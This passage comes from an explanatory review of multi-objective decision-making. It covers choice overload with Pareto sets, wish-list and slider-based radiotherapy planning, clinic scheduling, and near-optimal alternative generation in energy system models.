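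The shortcut fails if she prefers two separate alternatives to those between them. For example, if a tonne is worth about 714 euros to her at every level, A and C are equally good and B, which lies between them, is worse. With three or more objectives, there is no single order to search along. The advantage is therefore greatest with two objectives, where the Pareto set also tends to be smallest.

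Most of the consumer experiments also recorded satisfaction or whether people chose at all, rather than whether they found the option that suited them best. A shopper can leave without buying jam, but a depot still has to deliver its parcels the next day, so a planner who avoids choosing usually keeps the old plan. Few of the experiments offered as many options as a large Pareto set contains. The experiments don't support a fixed limit such as seven or thirty plans, but they do give reason for care when a person has many objectives, little time and no settled view of the trade-offs.

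### Experiments closer to planning

Practitioners have met this problem too, including energy planners whose stakeholders found large sets of alternatives hard to interpret. Controlled evidence is scarcer. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), people picked the best design in three problems, and were less accurate with 8 or 16 options than with 2. The study suggests that the larger sets exceeded what people could process.

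A simpler explanation is that having more options made it harder to pick the best design by luck. Someone guessing at random picks the best of two designs half the time, the best of eight 12.5 per cent of the time, and the best of 16 about 6 per cent of the time. The number of options also changed with the design problem, so the problems with more options may have been harder in other respects. A formula determined which design was best, so participants who sensibly disagreed with it were counted as wrong. A better test would vary the number of options within the same problem and measure how much value people lose, since the second-best of 16 designs may be almost as good as the best.

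Kivikangas, Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2025) varied the number of objectives instead. In their laboratory study, *Effects of many conflicting objectives on decision-makers' cognitive burden and decision consistency*, people made a series of choices between non-dominated options while the researchers measured their cognitive burden and the consistency of their choices. Both measures matter because people can find a task tiring and still choose well. The study of Colorado water managers also varied the number of objectives, but it recorded which plans they picked, not how much effort it took.

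It can be unclear whether offering several alternatives increases or reduces a person's overall effort. *Mixed Reality UI Adaptations with Inaccurate and Incomplete Objectives* (2023) proposes letting people choose among several Pareto-optimal screen layouts instead of automatically giving them one. Choosing takes effort, but a more usable layout may save effort afterwards. Similarly, an extra hour spent comparing plans at a depot is worthwhile if it saves the drivers an awkward route every morning. The paper leaves open how many layouts to show.

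### Negotiating over one to seven issues

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, measured mental load directly, though in a negotiation. Thirty-two people played tenants negotiating rental terms with a landlord played by the language model GPT-4. The negotiations covered one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent included, with seven options for each. The tenants could see how many points each option was worth to them, but not to the landlord.

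After each negotiation, the participants rated its load on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire with separate questions on mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Ratings of mental demand rose with the number of issues, which explained 96 per cent of their variation after allowing for differences between people. This figure measures how consistently the ratings rose, not by how much.

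The tenants' results, as a share of the best possible, did not fall when the number of issues rose from one to three, but fell sharply from three to five (d = 1.12) and again from five to seven (d = 0.97).

Everyone then did four more negotiations with a visual aid. A grid showed which options the landlord seemed likely to accept, judging by the offers so far, and a bar showed how close the two sides were to agreement. Reported mental demand fell with a partial η² of 0.654, which for a comparison within 32 people means the average reduction was about 1.35 times the standard deviation of the individual reductions. The aid helped more when there were more issues, and the tenants' results no longer fell significantly as issues were added. Agreements were 12.4 points closer to the Pareto front than without the aid when there were seven issues, but only 0.09 points closer when there was one.

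Some of this improvement may come from practice, because everyone used the aid in the second half. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because what people learned from the aid would have affected later negotiations without it. A separate group that did all eight negotiations without the aid would have shown how much people improve through practice alone. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the aid made the conversations shorter or longer. Its statistics for confidence are identical to those for time pressure, which looks like a copying error, so the claim that the aid raised confidence needs checking.

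More importantly, this experiment tests negotiation, not choice from a Pareto set. With seven issues there are 823,543 possible agreements, but a tenant can score any of them by adding up seven numbers. The difficult part is guessing what the landlord wants, whereas a depot manager choosing from a Pareto set has no opponent with hidden preferences. Adding issues also increased the number of possible agreements and turns. The drop after three issues is therefore no reason to limit a planning model to three objectives, and the researchers say that the threshold depends on the task.

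### What it costs to show less

Software can reduce the burden of choosing with a shortlist, a series of filters, navigation or a recommended default. Each of these saves effort by letting its designer make part of the decision.

For a shortlist, the cost is easy to calculate if we know the person's value function. Take the manager for whom getting below the local emissions limit matters most, so that A scores 0.44, B 0.60 and C 0.56. If the program shows her only A and C, she can get 0.56 at best. Suppose that with all three plans on the screen she finds B with probability q, and otherwise ends up with A or C equally often. Her expected score is:

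0.60q + 0.50(1 − q) = 0.50 + 0.10q

This is more than 0.56 whenever q is above 0.6, so the shortlist is worth having only if she would miss B more than 40 per cent of the time. She could plausibly miss it that often among 157 plans, but that is hard to believe with only three. However, the designer of the shortlist cannot do this calculation because it requires preferences that the manager has not yet expressed.

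Filters leave more of the decision to her. *User preference extraction using dynamic query sliders in conjunction with UPS-EMO algorithm* (2011) recommends sliders for exploring a set of plans, arguing that on-screen controls serve as memory aids for people who can process only a little information at once. This is plausible, but the paper argues for it rather than measuring it. Filters also treat small and large misses alike. If the manager sets a cost limit of 13,000 euros, B disappears for exceeding it by 1,000, just as C disappears for exceeding it by 7,000. The software could keep showing plans that narrowly miss one limit, perhaps in grey.

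Some tools do more of the filtering. *Paletteviz*, a method for visualising fronts with four or more objectives, responds to practitioners' wish to reduce a large set to a few critical points for further analysis. Somebody then has to define what makes a point critical. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) suggests merging objectives that conflict little. This would also make the set smaller, but whoever merges the objectives sets the trade-off between them.

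With navigation, the manager sees one plan at a time instead of the whole table. But she has to remember the plans she has already seen, and the designer chooses where she starts and which plans the computer has prepared. If she stops early, the designer's choices may affect the final plan more than her own do.

A recommended default requires the least effort from the person choosing, because she only has to accept or reject it. It presumably has the most influence on people who mainly want to save effort, since they are the most likely to accept it without looking further. If a program gave the depot's two rescaled objectives equal weights, A and C would tie. The order of the rows in a file could then determine which one the program recommends, and so whether the depot spends 10,000 euros or 20,000.

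The manager can check a filter before relying on it. For each of a few past days, she could choose a plan from the shortened list, then choose again from the full set a week later. If she often prefers a plan that the filter removed, the designer should change the filter or show her more plans.

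## Which approach suits radiotherapy and other health planning?

Hospitals have used several of these methods to plan radiotherapy for real patients. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) reviews three of the methods: goal programming, prioritised optimisation and navigation of a Pareto front.

### Why a treatment plan is a compromise

Radiation that destroys a tumour also harms healthy tissue. The prescribed dose, measured in gray (Gy), has to reach the whole target, which is the tumour plus a safety margin, while nearby organs should receive as little as possible. Some of those organs touch the target or overlap it, so a plan can't fully satisfy both aims. A prostate protocol used in *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (Wheeler, West and colleagues, 2024) prescribes 60 Gy and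 allows at most 15 per cent of the rectum to receive 56.8 Gy or more, and at most 3 per cent to receive 60 Gy.

The physician is the decision maker, and the analyst is usually a dosimetrist, a specialist in producing treatment plans. The physician writes a prescription before anyone has computed a plan. But Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* that some conflicts between doses only become apparent during planning, so the prescription may not address them.

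### Three ways to produce a plan

In manual planning, the dosimetrist translates the prescription into weights and limits, runs the optimiser, looks at the result, changes the settings and runs it again. The physician then approves the plan or sends it back. Müller and colleagues estimate that at Massachusetts General Hospital, prostate plans mostly pass at the first review and brain plans need about 1.5 rounds on average. This is in effect an interactive method, but the physician, who is the decision maker, is absent while the dosimetrist adjusts the plan. By the time she sees it, the dosimetrist has settled many of the trade-offs, and she may approve it because it meets the stated goals, even though she would have preferred a different compromise.

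Wish-list planning is an a priori method. The wish-list contains hard constraints, which no plan may break, and objectives in order of priority, each with a goal. The Erasmus MC Cancer Institute in Rotterdam developed the first such program, iCycle, and the manufacturer Elekta later built a version called mCycle. Trivellato, Caricato and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive dosimetric and clinical evaluation of lexicographic optimization-based planning for cervical cancer*, describe how mCycle works through the list twice:

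1. In the first pass, it takes the objectives in order and tries to bring each one to its goal. Whatever it achieves becomes a limit that later objectives must respect.
2. In the second pass, it returns to the objectives that met their goals and improves each as far as the limits allow, or until it reaches a level that the list describes as sufficient. Objectives that missed their goals stay where they were.

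The goals prevent the first objective from deciding the result alone, which is the main fault of a strict ranking. Suppose the depot manager puts cost first, with a goal of 15,000 euros, and emissions second, with a goal of 18 tonnes. Only B meets both goals, so she gets B instead of A, the result of the strict ranking.

Trivellato and colleagues' list for cervical cancer starts with a constraint that limits the volume of bowel receiving 45 Gy to less than 195 cubic centimetres, because physicians usually reject plans that break this limit. Target coverage has first priority, followed by objectives for the rectum, bladder, bowel and hips, some at several priority levels.

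Slider navigation is an a posteriori method. The software computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans for the patient and gives each objective a slider. In the system that Müller and colleagues used, n objectives require at least n + 1 plans, and the default is about 4n, so nine sliders draw on about 36 plans. When the user moves a slider, the software blends these plans and immediately redraws the dose on the scan. Blending suits radiation doses better than delivery vans, but the software must still convert the blend into a plan the treatment machine can deliver, which changes the doses slightly.

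### Both alternatives beat manual tuning

The strongest result for wish-lists comes from a study of iCycle, *Towards Fully Automated Multi‐Criterial Plan Generation* (2012). For 20 patients with head and neck cancer, the treating physician chose between an iCycle plan and a dosimetrist's manual plan, and the patient received the chosen plan. Thirteen of the patients had a further course of treatment to boost the dose, which brought the number of choices to 33. Physicians chose the iCycle plan 32 times (97 per cent). Neither the physicians nor the dosimetrists knew in advance whether a patient would have a competing iCycle plan, so the dosimetrists had no reason to work differently from usual.

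However, this is weak evidence of whose trade-offs were better. The iCycle plans reduced the average dose to the mouth by 2.8 Gy and to the swallowing muscles, oesophagus and larynx by 3.3 Gy, and for 15 patients they also covered the target better. A physician doesn't need unusual preferences to choose a plan that is better for most organs and for the tumour, just as any depot manager would choose B over D. The program also optimised the beam directions, whereas the dosimetrists chose theirs by hand, so part of the gain may not come from the wish-list.

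The mCycle study is a better test of preferences, because its automated and manual plans gave similar doses to the organs. Two oncologists, who did not know which plan was which, chose the automated one in 75 and 80 per cent of 20 cases respectively. When they preferred the manual plan, it tended to spare the organs slightly more and cover the target slightly less. The wish-list ranked coverage first for every patient, but the oncologists would have given up a little of it for some. Trivellato and colleagues are therefore considering a second wish-list that requires more sparing of the organs. Clinicians could then choose between two plans for each patient, which would be an a posteriori method with only two options.

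Optimisation and dose calculation took a median of four hours for a manual plan and just over one hour for an automated one. Tuning the wish-list on four other patients took five working days. If someone would have spent the three saved hours at the screen, the time saved would match the tuning time after about 13 patients. Six of the 20 automated plans needed small corrections by hand. One of the study's authors works for Elekta.

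Navigation has also compared well with manual planning. Craft, Hong and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy*, tested it on five patients with glioblastoma (a brain cancer) and five with pancreatic cancer. According to Wheeler and colleagues, navigation produced plans closer to what the oncologists wanted, and this study and two later ones found gains in planning efficiency of 70 to 90 per cent. In a study of stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, the median active planning time was 37 minutes with multi-objective planning and 91 minutes without it.

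Physicians' ratings also favour multi-objective planning. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two oncologists rated all nine multi-objective plans above the clinic's approved plans, without knowing which were which. However, the two sets came from different planning systems, so this comparison also can't separate the effect of the method from that of the software.

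These studies do not show whether it is better to state preferences before or after seeing the options. A dosimetrist who tunes weights by hand stops when the plan is acceptable or time runs out, and that plan may be some way from the Pareto front. Both alternatives search more thoroughly, so they could beat manual planning even if the timing of the preferences made no difference.

### Who should move the sliders?

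Müller and colleagues asked whether physicians would get better plans by doing the navigation themselves. Dosimetrists had already used sliders to make plans for 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. The physicians who had treated these patients then navigated a newly computed front for each one, without seeing the earlier plan. They used nine sliders on average for the prostate cases and 15 for the brain cases.

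Two weeks later, the physicians compared their own plans with the dosimetrists' plans without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had not taken part in the planning, also compared the prostate plans.

| Cases and judge | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, planning physician | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, planning physician | 2 | 6 | 2 |
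| Prostate, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Together, the planning physicians preferred the dosimetrists' plans by 12 to 5. The difference could be chance (sign test, p ≈ 0.14), and the second physician leaned the other way. Still, the result does not support the assumption that the person whose preferences count will get a better plan by operating the controls herself.

Müller and colleagues think the dosimetrists did well because they were experienced and knew what the physicians liked. The physicians had minimal training, which is a more likely explanation for their results than the number of sliders, since they did no better with nine than with 15. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning*, on cancer of the upper throat, also warns that navigation is demanding for physicians with little practice, and that results vary between them. Lack of practice may matter less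 for people whose job is planning. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) studied novice planners and reached a favourable conclusion, as their title indicates: *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*.

The physicians' choices on the sliders did not match their later judgements. Their prostate plans exposed less of the rectum and bladder to high doses than the dosimetrists' plans, but also covered less of the target. When shown the finished prostate plans side by side, the planning physician chose the dosimetrist's plan in six of the eight cases where there was a preference. Later researchers have nevertheless cited the study as evidence that physicians prefer to spare the rectum and bladder at the expense of target coverage. Most of the preferences were slight and every plan was clinically acceptable, so near-indifference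 may explain the reversal. Moving one slider at a time may also draw attention to the organ on that slider and away from the rest of the plan.

Both sets of plans came from navigation, so the study tests who should choose but does not test when. Its best argument for involving physicians is a single brain case, in which the physician exceeded the brainstem dose limit to cover the tumour better. Dosimetrists usually respect such limits. In the blind comparison, the same physician wanted something halfway between the two plans. A wish-list with the brainstem limit as a hard constraint could not have produced such a compromise.

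The physicians also said that navigating helped them understand the trade-offs. Navigating took them 10 minutes on average for a prostate case and 16 for a brain case. With practice, the prostate time fell to seven minutes, about as long as a physician already takes to review a manual plan. Müller and colleagues estimate a time saving of about 30 per cent for brain cases, but the times for ordinary planning come from staff interviews and published averages.

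### When the sliders mislead

The end of a slider can misrepresent the limit of what is possible, but a physician using it will naturally treat it as that limit. Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, generated the set of plans ten times with identical settings for one patient with cancer at the base of the tongue. The goal was a mean dose below 50 Gy to the upper and middle swallowing muscles, which received 55.1 Gy in the original plan. The software showed this goal as reachable in seven runs and unreachable in three. They suspect that randomness in the optimiser caused the difference.

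Ten runs on one patient cannot establish how common this is. Even for this patient, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 35 to 93 per cent. But the finding matters, because an important reason to compute the front first is to learn whether a goal is feasible. If each run misses with a probability of 0.3, three independent runs all miss with a probability of 0.027. Generating one set took about 13 minutes, so repeating it is a reasonable precaution when an important goal looks infeasible.

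Conversion to a deliverable plan can also push a dose over its limit. Across the study's ten patients, it shifted mean doses by at most 0.7 Gy and maximum doses by at most 1.8 Gy. One of these small shifts took the dose to a patient's spinal canal over its limit, and the planner had to start again. Navigating right up to the limit is therefore unwise for an organ where a small overdose is dangerous.

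On average, navigation reduced the dose to the upper and middle swallowing muscles by 2.0 Gy and to the lower ones by 3.4 Gy, compared with plans based on a library of earlier cases. Three of the ten navigated plans fell slightly short of the coverage goal for the region that receives a precautionary dose. The benefit to patients may be modest. Howard and colleagues compare their results with DARS, a randomised trial in which median reductions of 7.5 and 21.4 Gy raised patients' scores on a swallowing questionnaire by 7.2 points, below the trial's target of 10 points.

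Generating and navigating the plans took an average of 40 minutes per patient, which was too long for the department to do for everyone. The planner also followed a fixed order of priority when moving the sliders: spinal cord and brainstem first, then the main targets, then the swallowing muscles, and so on. The study therefore used an a posteriori tool to apply largely a priori preferences. It measured what the tool can achieve, but no oncologist judged whether the compromises were right.

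### What the protocol leaves out

In brachytherapy, the plan sets how long the radioactive source stays at each of a series of positions inside the body. BRIGHT, a program from a Dutch group, uses an evolutionary algorithm to produce a set of plans. Amsterdam University Medical Center uses a version with two objectives, covering the target and sparing organs, to treat prostate cancer.

When the developers applied the same two objectives to cervical cancer, the plans surpassed every aim in the international protocol, but clinicians still found them unacceptable. Clinicians also care about the shape of the dose, as Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) explain in *The versatility of evolutionary intelligent tri‐objective treatment planning for cervical cancer brachytherapy*. Many want it to resemble a pear, as it has in decades of successful treatment, although no clinical study has proved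 that this shape is better. The protocol's numerical aims did not capture this preference, so a wish-list based on them would have missed it too. The developers worked with clinical teams to define extra aims and made these a separate third objective. A clinician can therefore still see whether a plan meets the official protocol and how much it gives up to satisfy local preferences.

Three objectives produce a larger set of plans, and BRIGHT can store up to 1,000. To leave the user fewer to review, it drops plans that trade a large loss for a negligible gain. Suppose plan y has a coverage score 0.001 higher than plan x but is 0.3 worse on the extra aims, with equal sparing. Ordinary dominance would keep both, but BRIGHT ignores coverage differences of up to 0.002, so it drops y. The remaining plans fall almost in a line, so the clinician can scroll through them in order, which should be easier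 than searching an unordered table.

Like the depot's environmental score, each objective still combines several measurements. The sparing score depends mostly on whichever organ is furthest from its aim, so a plan that burdens the bladder and one that burdens the rectum equally can score nearly the same, and the algorithm may keep only one. The screen lists the dose to each organ, but the other plan may not be among those the planner can choose from.

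In an earlier comparison on 81 cases, BRIGHT's set contained at least one plan that met every protocol aim in 88.9 per cent of cases, while the plans used in the clinic did so in 47.2 per cent. The new version takes less than four minutes to run. The evidence from clinicians is more limited. Two oncologists, a physicist and a radiation therapy technologist looked at six cases, each planned with four variants of the third objective. With three of the variants, they found at least one acceptable plan for every patient. This was an undemanding test, because nobody asked them whether they preferred that plan to the manual one.

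### Navigating first, then planning automatically

Wheeler and colleagues combine sliders with a fixed protocol. Developers at the Velindre Cancer Centre in Cardiff calibrated an automatic planner for two other hospitals, using ten past prostate patients from each. The procedure works as follows:

1. For one past patient, the program makes a complete plan for every combination of a few settings, typically three to five values for each trade-off.
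2. The operator moves sliders through these plans until the balance looks right, and the program stores the corresponding weights.
3. The operator checks the weights on other past patients. If some have unusual anatomy, the operator can navigate those cases too and average the weights.
4. For each new patient, the program applies the stored protocol without further questions. It adjusts its internal targets to the patient's anatomy, so that it keeps reducing the organ doses while preserving the chosen balance.

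Covering every combination of four trade-offs with five values each requires 625 plans, so the operator navigates at most about four trade-offs at a time before moving on to the next few.

The Velindre team moved the sliders themselves, in discussion with each hospital and with its existing plans as a guide. The resulting protocols were then used to plan 20 new cases per hospital automatically. An oncologist and a dosimetrist at each hospital compared the automatic plans with the manual plans the patients had received, without knowing which was which. They preferred the automatic plan in 90 per cent of cases at one hospital and 65 per cent at the other, or 31 of 40 overall. The mean dose to the rectum was 3.7 and 1.8 Gy lower in the automatic plans.

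The method depends on a balance chosen for one patient carrying over to others, which Wheeler and colleagues tested. Switching between two very different slider positions changed the first patient's mean rectal dose by 7.4 Gy. The same switch changed it by an average of 8.7 Gy in the other nine calibration patients. The program therefore reproduces a chosen balance fairly well. The test did not address whether every patient should have the same balance, and Wheeler and colleagues recommend comparing their protocol with navigation for each patient.

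This hybrid answers the main objection to a priori methods, because the hospital sees real trade-offs before it fixes the rule. The results also showed one hospital that its manual plans had fitted the dose closely to the target at the expense of the rectum, which its clinicians did not want. It then changed how it planned by hand. Both hospitals still settled on a balance fairly close to their existing practice, although the sliders offered further reductions in the rectal dose. Wheeler and colleagues attribute this to proportionate caution about a new technique. Anchoring would produce the same result, because the old plans guided the calibration.

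Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool*, go further and remove navigation. Their program computes a Pareto set for the patient, but nobody looks at it. Instead, the program selects the plan that gives every objective equal weight, converts it and corrects the result. Despite the Pareto set, this is an a priori method in practice, because the hospital fixed the objectives, limits and weights before the patient arrived.

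In a ten-month pilot, three dosimetrists used the program for 41 patients. They typically spent another ten minutes improving each plan, and every plan then passed the physician's review. They complained most often about small areas of high dose inside organs, because the objectives did not control where these areas appeared. Huang and colleagues say that routine clinical use of multi-objective planning is still rare in the United States, and attribute this to the work of generating, navigating and converting the plans.

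### Wish-list or sliders?

The comparisons of fixed rules with navigation are indirect or mix several differences. Howard and colleagues note that their dose reductions for the swallowing muscles, 2.0 and 3.4 Gy, are similar to the averages of 2.9 and 3.3 Gy from two wish-list studies, one of which also counted the oesophagus and larynx. But those studies had different patients and measured the improvement against different plans, so the similar figures do not show that the methods are equally good. *Planning comparison of five automated treatment planning solutions* compares a navigated system with four others for head and neck cancer and tests for differences in mean organ doses. These systems differ in their optimisers as well as in when someone chooses a compromise, and a lower mean dose does not show which compromise a physician would prefer.

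For common cancers with similar anatomy, such as most prostate cases, a fixed protocol is the better default. There is good evidence that physicians like the resulting plans, the plans are consistent, and the setup work is spread over many patients. Calibrating the protocol by navigation seems wiser than writing the priorities from memory. The case for navigating with sliders is stronger when the anatomy is unusual, when the patient has had radiation before, or when a physician might reasonably break a standard limit. Howard and colleagues suggest reserving navigation for such complex cases, and add that it could help oncologists discuss the options with patients, who may have their own views on the risk of losing the ability to swallow.

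A department can take a middle course between giving everyone the same treatment plan and starting each one from nothing. Müller and colleagues expect future systems to produce a good starting plan automatically and let the physician adjust it with a few sliders. Long, Matuszak and colleagues (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis for lexicographic ordering in radiation therapy treatment planning*, propose a way to identify the meaningful trade-offs between criteria during planning. Used with a wish-list, this method could show the oncologist how much better the bladder would be spared if target coverage were reduced by 1 per cent, so she would need to intervene only where the trade-off is attractive.

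Such a system would also allow the missing experiment, in which a physician adjusts the automatic plan and, some weeks later, chooses between the original and the adjusted plan without knowing which is which. The optimiser, the patient and the physician would be the same for both. If physicians mostly preferred their adjusted plans, the extra minutes spent adjusting would be worthwhile. If they did no better than chance, as in Müller and colleagues' study, the fixed protocol would be enough for those cases.

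### Clinics and emergency departments

The lessons from radiotherapy apply only partly to the outpatient clinics and emergency departments that Boresta and colleagues describe. Scheduling a clinic is more like the depots' problem, because it recurs every day and nobody could navigate a front each morning. Managers could therefore test an exchange rate between waiting and overtime on past days, then fix it. Unlike a radiotherapy plan, which a physician always checks before treatment, a daily timetable may go out unread. A poor rate could then persist for months unless somebody regularly compares the timetables with what patients and staff report.

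Opening a separate pathway for minor injuries is a single, lasting decision that affects people with different interests, so the planning team has good reason to compare alternatives and little to gain from automating the choice. The team could prepare a few workable designs, with the waiting times and staffing hours for each. BRIGHT's first attempt at cervical cancer suggests that the team should also show nurses and doctors the actual rosters, in case the totals leave out something they care about.

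## Which approach suits energy planning?

Planning a heating network or a national programme of wind farms is more like opening a new pathway in an emergency department than planning a course of radiotherapy. The decision is made once, lasts for decades and affects people with different interests. Most energy planners have nevertheless relied on models that minimise cost. These are in effect a priori methods, even if the modeller never asked anyone for a preference.

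### Least cost as a preference fixed in advance

An energy system optimisation model calculates how much of each technology to build and how to run it, so that supply meets demand at the lowest total cost. Modellers usually add strict limits, such as no net emissions by 2045. Expressed as a weighted sum, the objective gives cost a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. The emissions limit takes priority over cost, since no saving would justify exceeding it by even one tonne. Public opposition to new power lines has no effect on the result unless the modeller turns it into a limit too.

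Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, accept this approach for roughly estimating what an energy transition will cost, but object to treating the cheapest design as advice on what to build. Many concerns are too vague to express as strict limits, and the cost figures are uncertain forecasts. Very different designs can also cost almost the same. Across six studies, allowing costs to rise 2 per cent above the minimum changed the amount of wind power by up to 47 per cent of the system's total renewable capacity, and solar power by up to 68 per cent.

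Suppose a town needs 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of heat a year. Heat pumps are forecast to supply it at 50 euros per megawatt-hour and biomass boilers at 54. The model's least-cost plan uses only heat pumps, at 5 million euros a year. If the forecast for biomass were 49 euros, less than 10 per cent lower, the plan would use only biomass.

### Searching near the least-cost plan

Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) began with Brill's argument that a good plan can look inferior in an incomplete model. Energy modellers now use it in three steps:

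1. Find the lowest possible cost, f\*.
2. State how much more would be acceptable, as a share ε of that cost. This allowance is called the slack.
3. Search within the larger budget for designs that differ from one another.

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, write the third step as:

minimise the sum of wᵢxᵢ over the chosen technologies i, subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f\*, and x ∈ S

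Here xᵢ is the capacity or output of technology i. The analyst changes the weights wᵢ from run to run to push the search in different directions, not to express preferences. A weight of 1 on heat pumps and 0 on everything else gives the design with the fewest heat pumps, and a weight of −1 gives the design with the most.

With a slack of 5 per cent, the town can spend another 250,000 euros a year. Each GWh it moves from heat pumps to biomass costs 4,000 euros, so biomass can supply between 0 and 62.5 GWh of the heat. Heat pumps are then a "must-have" technology, because every design within the budget needs them for at least 37.5 GWh. With a slack of 8 per cent, biomass could supply all the heat, so heat pumps are no longer essential. A claim that a technology is indispensable therefore means little unless the slack is given. Lombardi and colleagues recommend this test, which takes one extra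 run, for any such claim based on a least-cost result. They also warn against reading each range separately. With a slack of 8 per cent, for example, the town can do without either heat pumps or biomass, but it still needs one of them.

Sliders are more reliable here than at the depot, because a town can install half as many heat pumps. If two designs are within budget in a convex model, any mixture of them is too. This isn't guaranteed when the model includes all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a geothermal plant.

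### How near-optimal designs differ from a Pareto front

If the town's two objectives are cost and emissions, and both technologies count as carbon-neutral, the Pareto set contains only the all-heat-pump design. Every mixture costs more without reducing emissions. Yet a mixture may be the better plan if the local grid is weak or the neighbours dislike the noise of heat pumps. MGA keeps these mixtures even though they are dominated.

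MGA can also miss designs that a Pareto front would include. Suppose a design using a third technology costs 20 per cent more than one using heat pumps but needs far less land. It would be Pareto-optimal if land use were an objective, but an MGA search with a cost slack of 10 per cent would exclude it.

A study of Portugal's energy system in 2050 shows the benefit of keeping the extra designs. In *The optimal is not always the best*, de Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) calculated five environmental impacts, including land, water and material use, for 260 carbon-neutral designs that cost at most 10 per cent more than the cheapest. Some had impacts up to 50 per cent lower than the cheapest design. The cost model did not account for most of these impacts, so the search found the lower-impact designs only because it produced a varied set.

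Once somebody has measured an impact, however, it is better to optimise it directly, because the best of 260 designs that a computer generated for other reasons may be far from the best possible. Lombardi and colleagues say that multi-objective optimisation is not best suited to more than two or three objectives. That is fair for methods that compute a whole front, but methods such as NIMBUS handle more objectives by exploring only part of it. MGA has a clearer advantage when people cannot yet say what their objectives are.

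### How much extra cost do people accept?

The slack is a preference about cost, and modellers usually choose it. According to Lombardi and colleagues, modellers often default to between 2 and 20 per cent, a range with only narrow historical support from the United Kingdom. Vågerö and colleagues (2025) let people in Longyearbyen, a Norwegian settlement in the Arctic, use an interactive tool to explore many near-optimal designs and select the ones they preferred. Bergup and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people seem to accept extra cost to improve other objectives.

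It is harder to establish how much extra cost residents would accept. If a resident says she would pay 20 per cent more than the lowest cost, but then uses sliders to pick a design that costs 50 per cent more, the planner has to decide which figure to believe.

Her choice may reflect considered priorities. People in an isolated Arctic town have good reason to pay for a system that is less likely to fail, and she may not have known how much she valued reliability until she explored the alternatives with the sliders. If so, 20 per cent was a guess she made before seeing them.

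She may also have a poor grasp of the cost. A household cannot work out its monthly payment from a percentage of total system cost, and she will not have to pay for a hypothetical system. If she still gives 20 per cent as her limit after choosing, this explanation becomes more likely, because someone who had understood the cost and changed her mind would presumably also raise her limit.

The interface could produce the same result even if the user had no strong preference. The cheapest design often lies at one end of a slider, so someone who leaves the slider near the middle gets a more expensive one. In the town that needs 100 GWh of heat, a design halfway between heat pumps and biomass costs 4 per cent extra. If hydrogen at 200 euros per megawatt-hour replaced biomass, the halfway design would cost 150 per cent extra. Her choice also partly reflects the slack the researchers allowed, because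 if they had set it at 20 per cent, she could not have picked a design costing 50 per cent more.

Choices made with sliders can therefore show that people do not simply want the cheapest system, but they are weaker evidence of what people would pay. In an experiment, researchers could randomly give some people sliders with a narrower range and show everyone the effect on their household bill. They could then point out any gap between people's chosen system and their stated limit, and let them revise either.

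Bergup and colleagues raise a different concern, that the researchers in Longyearbyen chose the performance measures themselves. A resident who cared about something the measures left out could express it only indirectly, through her choice of technologies.

### Starting from what stakeholders care about

Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which has 37,600 students, wants to supply the 210 GWh or so of energy it uses each year without greenhouse gas emissions by 2045. Esser and colleagues (2025) modelled the campus with the people who run it and used MGA to look for alternative designs. Even at 10 per cent above the lowest cost, no heating technology was indispensable. But the stakeholders found the large set of designs difficult to interpret, according to Bergup and colleagues.

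This could be choice overload, though the evidence is a remark about one project, not a measurement. How the designs were described may have contributed as much as how many there were. Esser and colleagues analysed them mainly as mixes of technologies, so a student representative had to work out for herself what a larger pellet boiler would mean for the campus.

Bergup and colleagues used the same model but began by asking 16 people, from university managers and building staff to students and a climate group, what mattered to them. The researchers turned the answers into 11 measurable objectives, including investment cost, exposure to energy price changes, the campus area required and the number of lorry deliveries.

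Ten of these eleven objectives then guided the search. The eleventh, the diversity of energy sources, depends on the whole mix of technologies, so the researchers calculated it only for the finished designs. For each of the ten, they identified the technologies that raise it most and, except for lorry deliveries, those that raise it least. For example, only pellet boilers and a plant burning biological waste need lorry deliveries, so the solver maximised their combined output in one run and minimised it in another. Similar runs for the other nine objectives, with slacks of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, together with an ordinary search by technology and the least-cost design, gave 691 alternatives. Some groups contained the same technologies and produced identical results, so there were fewer distinct designs.

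The guided search covered a wider range than the ordinary one on four objectives: investment cost, staffing, technical difficulty and campus area. This may not be due to the interviews, because the guided search had 560 runs and the ordinary one only 130. For these four objectives, the guided search also varied how much equipment to install, whereas the ordinary search varied only how much energy each technology produced. With more than 5 per cent slack, maximising installed capacity also led to some designs with equipment that the campus would never use. A fairer test would give both searches the same number of runs and let both vary installed capacity.

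### Where eleven stakeholders agreed and disagreed

The researchers then interviewed 12 of the 16 people again. Two of the 12 answered jointly, which gave 11 sets of preferences. The researchers asked for swing weights and, for the most important objectives, the midpoints needed to draw curved scoring functions. Because the designs already existed, they could base the swing questions on the designs' actual ranges instead of guesses.

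The interviews also tested whether a good score on one objective could make up for a bad score on another. Most people rejected full compensation, so the researchers used a formula that penalises uneven results:

V = (w₁v₁^γ + … + wₖvₖ^γ)^(1/γ)

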